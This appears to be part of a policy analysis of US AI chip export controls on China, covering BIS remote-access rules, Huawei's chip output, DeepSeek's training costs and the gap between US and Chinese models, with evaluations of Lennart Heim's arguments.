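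BIS dealt first with Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) said Chinese companies may have had 18 months to buy Blackwell chips without licences, though Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap. The guidance did not cover Chinese companies that rented the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

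The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented chips by requiring a licence for the chip rather than for the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The data centre's owner also needs one if it starts serving such customers later.

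Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is only about 330 B200s, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Sellers also need licences to supply non-American buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

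The rule uses the same means that Heim and his co-authors reserved for uncooperative Chinese cloud companies, but applies it to data-centre operators of every nationality. This largely answers their worry that customers would switch to foreign cloud companies, because those companies want American chips too. The rule also goes further than they did. It covers ordinary Chinese companies as well as blacklisted ones, and its limit is well below the "thousands" of chips that concerned them. But BIS will consider applications case by case, and in its summary it describes the restriction as applying to overseas data centres. So Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips in American data centres, where Heim thought the United States had the most control.

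An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, may be hard to enforce. The same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so an operator would have to know what its customer is using them for.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not Commerce, with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. Affected companies will still depend on BIS to interpret the rule and issue licences.

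### Three million dies from TSMC

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules barred it from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. A Chinese company placed the orders as Huawei's proxy, and TSMC made the dies on its 7-nanometre process. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim blamed TSMC for "lacking basic due diligence" and put the total at about 3 million dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure of more than 2.9 million.

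Heim estimated that the dies gave China as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of these dies and has about 79% of the H100's TPP.

3,000,000 ÷ 2 = 1,500,000 chips

1,500,000 × 0.79 ≈ 1,190,000 H100-equivalents

Some chips fail when the manufacturer joins the dies to each other and to their memory. Heim's estimate of one million chips assumes that about one in six fails. If a third failed, the total would be nearer 800,000. The older Ascend 910B has one die and roughly half the speed, so which of the two chips Huawei built makes little difference to the total computing power. The estimate is sound as a measure of raw speed, but it ignores Huawei's weaker software.

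It measures what the dies could supply, but Huawei took time to turn them into chips. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, some of them from SMIC, China's leading foundry. At 0.4 of an H100 per die, they are equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s.

Heim wrote that the breach was far larger than even the highest estimates of smuggling, which typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. He was right on the evidence available in 2025. If the $7 billion figure for sales linked to Alice Huang is correct, the difference is much smaller. If the 230,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they would equal almost a quarter of Heim's figure of one million. If they were B200s, they would equal more than half.

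The production figures also weaken Heim's comparison of H20 sales with Huawei's output, which relied on Lutnick's figure of 200,000 chips a year. Patel and colleagues thought that figure was far too low. A million H20s would have been only slightly more than the 805,000 Ascends Huawei made in 2025, and the H20 is the slower chip. Lutnick's figure is closer to what Huawei could make without foreign parts.

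The United States responded in January 2025 with a stricter rule for foundries. If a chip designer is not on an approved list, the foundry must presume that an advanced chip is for AI data centres and needs a licence, unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to show otherwise. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting networking chips and processors from TSMC through shell companies, so the January 2025 rule may not have been enough.

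### The machines that make the chips

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC dies by about mid-2026. After that, its output would depend on Chinese factories, which can produce dies for years, and on the foreign machines inside them. Heim credits the US government for restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2018 and for banning AI chip exports to China in 2022.

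The machines restricted in 2018 print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Without them, a chipmaker can still make 7-nanometre chips by printing each fine layer in several passes with older equipment. The passes must line up almost perfectly, and any misalignment between them is called overlay. In October 2023 the United States restricted machines with an overlay of 2.4 nanometres or less. These included the 1980i, made by the Dutch company ASML, which TSMC, Intel and SMIC all used for 7-nanometre chips. The Dutch government's limit was 1.5 nanometres, so it did not cover the 1980i. The United States could still restrict it by claiming authority over any machine with any amount of American technology in it.

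But the limit applied only if the buyer would use the machine for advanced chips. A company could equip a fab for older chips and convert it later. In October 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC could still receive the 1980i everywhere except at the two fabs where it made 7-nanometre chips. China had more than 100 fabs built or under construction, and ASML expected the rules to affect "a handful of fabs" and 10 to 15% of its sales there. Heim later wrote that blacklisted companies had built "literal bridges" to reach equipment in neighbouring buildings that were not on the list.

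Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of machines. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

As a result, China has plenty of capacity but cannot make the best chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 45,000 advanced wafers (the discs from which dies are cut) a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, although 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced printing machines until after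 2030. The 2018 restriction on EUV has held, but the 2023 limits left out too many fabs to stop China from expanding its capacity.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

Memory now limits Huawei more than dies do. Heim wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies had stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 ban to last "the next few years". He probably underestimated how soon the ban would cause a shortage, because Patel and colleagues expected one by the end of 2025, and in Epoch AI's model the stockpile runs out in 2026.

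Forecasts for the year have varied widely. Patel and colleagues thought that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in all. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips, which is also the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

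Much of the difference comes from a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei intends it for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's text and needs less bandwidth. The table shows Epoch AI's unit estimates, converted at about half an H100 for each 950 and 0.79 of one for each 910C.

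| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** | | **880,000** |

Chips with foreign memory supply more than 40% of this computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced for it that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

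In 2026 Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, so this comparison understates Huawei's importance to China. Huawei's output provides roughly as much computing power as all the chips Washington had approved for China by May 2026, most of which Beijing kept out.

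## DeepSeek: have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3. The company reported that the final training run used about 2,000 Nvidia H800s and cost $5.6 million, though V3 was better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at about 4% of the price. A week later the Nasdaq share index fell more than 3% in a day.

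If a Chinese company could come this close with so few chips, restricting chips looked pointless or even harmful. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress. Heim replied in an essay with Sihao Huang, who has written on China's AI policy, and in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), written with Ashley Lin.

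### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure is the cost of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour.

$5,600,000 ÷ $2 = 2,800,000 chip-hours

2,800,000 ÷ 2,000 chips = 1,400 hours, or about 58 days

Heim and Huang pointed out that this leaves out staff, data, earlier experiments and infrastructure. The 2,000 H800s used for the V3 run would cost $60 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek also owned 10,000 A100s from before the controls and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. Heim treated the 50,000 figure as a rumour on the Just Security podcast, but if it is right, the V3 run used about 4% of those chips. He and Huang think DeepSeek needed a large stock of chips to find its efficient methods by trial and error. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence.

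They also objected that the test of the controls had barely begun. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until BIS repaired its rule in October 2023, so V3 shows nothing about how well the repaired rule works. The RAND article adds that if BIS had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. To finish in the same 58 days it would have needed:

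2,000 × 6.7 = 13,400 H20s

That would not have been very hard. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, so 13,400 chips is little more than 1% of a year's supply. Fixing the controls earlier would have made V3 more expensive but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

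Heim was surprised that V3's low cost surprised people. According to the RAND article, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months for 12 years.

144 months ÷ 8 = 18 halvings

2^18 ≈ 262,000

Chip performance per dollar also doubles every two years. The article gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That 200-fold drop is close to the 256-fold drop (2^6 × 2^2) expected from the two trends together over four years.

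V3 also fits the trend fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 21 trillion trillion operations and training V3 took 3.4 trillion trillion, or 6.2 times fewer. The two models came out 21 months apart, and halving the compute every eight months gives a reduction of 2^(21/8) over that time, which is also about 6.2 times. V3 was the better model, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but the trend explains much of the reduction.

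Heim distinguishes two effects of such gains. The access effect lets a company reach a given capability with fewer chips. The performance effect lets a company with many chips use the same methods to build something better. If a new method doubles what each chip achieves, a company with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 4,000, and a company with 200,000 can do what used to take 400,000. The larger company still has 100 times the effective computing power. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American companies could copy them.

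The performance effect is less reassuring for a dangerous use that requires only a fixed level of capability, because a hostile user who has reached that level doesn't need the best model. Heim and Huang accept this for uses that involve a single user, but expect the controls to matter more for uses such as mass surveillance, which takes a great deal of computing power.

They also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." This is good evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, because Liang said it in 2024, before the debate over V3. But they go too far in citing Liang for a fourfold "compute disadvantage". He was estimating how much more computing power Chinese labs' methods needed to get the same result, not how many chips the labs had, and half of the gap came from less efficient use of data.

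### Why one good model is weak evidence

Heim mainly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry much more than any single training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their computing power for deployment. He compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out many other products.

In May 2025 Heim estimated that the US had roughly ten times as much total computing power as China. Suppose American companies have a million chips, Chinese companies have 100,000, and training a leading model takes 20,000 chips for a few months.

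| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips training one leading model | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips left for everything else | 980,000 | 80,000 |

Both countries get the model, but the United States has 12 times as many chips left to serve users, run experiments and support competing labs. Heim often explains that if an AI system can do the job of a remote colleague, the number of such colleagues a country can employ depends on how many chips it has.

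Larger training runs would also become harder for China. Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. A B200 is about three times as fast as a 910C by published speeds, which supports his estimate. The larger cluster would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate.

Soon after releasing R1, DeepSeek stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number. Heim saw this as an early sign of a chip shortage, while DeepSeek blamed a cyberattack. The episode is weak evidence of a shortage, because American companies with far more chips have also struggled with sudden surges of users.

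A larger weakness of the deployment argument is that DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. An American or Malaysian company can run them on its own Nvidia chips, so China needs no chips to serve those users. Heim's claim that a shortage of computing power limits China's influence abroad is therefore true of Chinese AI services but much less true of Chinese models.

Deployment is also the easiest work to move to Huawei's chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, ByteDance and Tencent planned to deploy their models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 that Blablová and Rahman examined, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. So the controls may restrict training more, and deployment less, than Heim's argument suggests.

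### The case that the controls backfired

Brookings argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become efficient, and that once China can make its own leading chips, it will have both the chips and the better methods.

The RAND article replies that American companies also work hard to save computing power, and that if scarcity produced better innovation, small startups would lead the field. The point about startups is weak, because they lack money and staff as well as chips. A better test is whether Chinese models are now much cheaper to run than American ones of similar ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven sets of tasks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven (CAISI, 2026). This is a modest advantage,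 and some of it may come from DeepSeek accepting lower profits.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, focuses more on the chip industry. It argues that the controls take revenue from American companies and give Huawei a protected market. It favors restricting chipmaking machines instead, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

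There is some evidence for this. A report covered by Hale (2026) concluded that US export controls helped China resolve chokepoints in its tech supply chain. Tech Policy Press notes that Chinese companies increasingly design products for Chinese chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

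But a market share also rises when imports fall, and Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even with that growth, it calculated that Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. So Huawei can take over its home market while China falls further behind.

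The gap between individual chips also seems to be widening. Blablová and Rahman put it at threefold in July 2025. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. On those figures, matching 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips would already take 500,000 to 800,000 of Huawei's.

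Broader trade figures are less useful here. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) cites a European Commission study that found China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. Most of that period came before the AI chip controls, and the figure covers all kinds of chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies, counting the chips those companies rent abroad. These estimates can be used to roughly quantify the backfire argument.

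| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China rents through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 exports | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are entirely right, strict enforcement makes Chinese production strong and a looser policy keeps it weak. The United States would still have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement would give it a much larger lead in 2027. Stronger Chinese production would therefore cancel the benefit of the controls by 2030, but not make them harmful up to then. This comparison excludes Nvidia's lost revenue and what a stronger Chinese chip industry might do after 2030, which is ITIF's main worry.

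Heim and Huang wrote that the controls buy time, and Heim doesn't claim they can work forever. Wessner (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

### How long is "not yet"?

In January 2025 it was reasonable to say that the controls had not had time to work. The tightened rule was 15 months old, and Chinese data centres still had plenty of chips bought before it took effect. But nobody can refute a claim that controls need more time unless it includes a deadline. The rule is now more than three years old, and companies will soon want to replace the H800s they bought in 2023.

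Early in 2025 Heim told Just Security that China would "continue developing good models", and that people should not expect two years of controls to stop this. Another good Chinese model therefore isn't much evidence against his analysis. It would count against his analysis if the American lead in total computing power shrank despite firm enforcement, or if Chinese labs kept up without American chips as training runs grew to hundreds of thousands of chips.

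Heim could still attribute any Chinese success to loopholes, since Chinese companies have had H20s, dies from TSMC and rented chips abroad. He may well be right each time. But the government has to judge the controls it can actually enforce, and after four years of loopholes it shouldn't assume that the next version will have none.

### Heim's forecast for 2025

In May 2025 Heim made a forecast that is easier to check: "China will likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year." He thought this would matter little because the United States would still have far more chips. The comparison below uses Epoch AI's scores, which combine each model's results on many tests into a single number.

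| Time in 2025 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of May | o3, 146.8 | Qwen3, 139.3 | 7.4 |
| Late July | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3 Thinking, 145.3 | 2.2 |
| End of December | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |

Heim's forecast overestimated China. For about two weeks in the summer the gap was within the margin of error, but then OpenAI released GPT-5, and by the end of the year the gap was slightly wider than when Heim wrote. The best Chinese score of 2025 was a little below that of o3, released in April. CAISI (2025) also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model when the Beijing company Moonshot released it in November, lagged behind the leading American models.

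Measurements of the gap from 2026 differ widely. Stanford's annual AI Index put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at only 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state-run China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind.

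A percentage gap can look small because the best models all score close to the maximum on older public tests. In CAISI's results, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
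| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 78% | 44% |

DeepSeek may have tuned V4 for the public tests, or the private ones may be harder. CAISI also combined its results on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800.

3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has some stake in the answer. But it chose its tests before it saw the scores, and Epoch AI independently found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

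The lag may have been shorter in 2026. Epoch AI found that from January the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 did less well in a preliminary US government test that simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

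China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. The 2026 estimates of four and eight months show no sign that it is growing, even though the United States has repeatedly tightened its controls. If the controls strongly affected the quality of the best models, the gap should have grown. Heim can answer that he never expected model quality to be where the controls had their main effect, but the gap would also not have grown if the controls did nothing.

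### Signs of a shortage

The evidence about chips is more favourable to Heim. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This implies that about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies would otherwise come from H200 exports, smuggling and rented chips. The companies would hardly go to such trouble to get American chips if they had enough of their own. The estimate also suggests that the existing controls are much less effective than they could be.

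Kimi K3 is poor evidence that Chinese labs can do without Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that the model's release exposed how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, and that a US agency was mapping the practice.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese AI could lag by up to nine months. Both articles also mention a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, so chips would not be the only cause of a slowdown.

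If Moonshot's pace depends directly on its computing power, a doubled interval between models would mean about half of that power is abroad, which is close to what Rhodium's figures imply for China as a whole. Moonshot may also have reasons to exaggerate how much the new American rule will hurt. But its expectation is fairly easy to check. K3 came out in July 2026, so at the usual pace the next major model is due around January 2027 and the one after that in July. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a licence under the November 2026 rule, so the July model is the first that the rule could delay by much. If Moonshot releases that model on time, without American chips and with no loss of quality, it will be strong evidence against Heim's argument.
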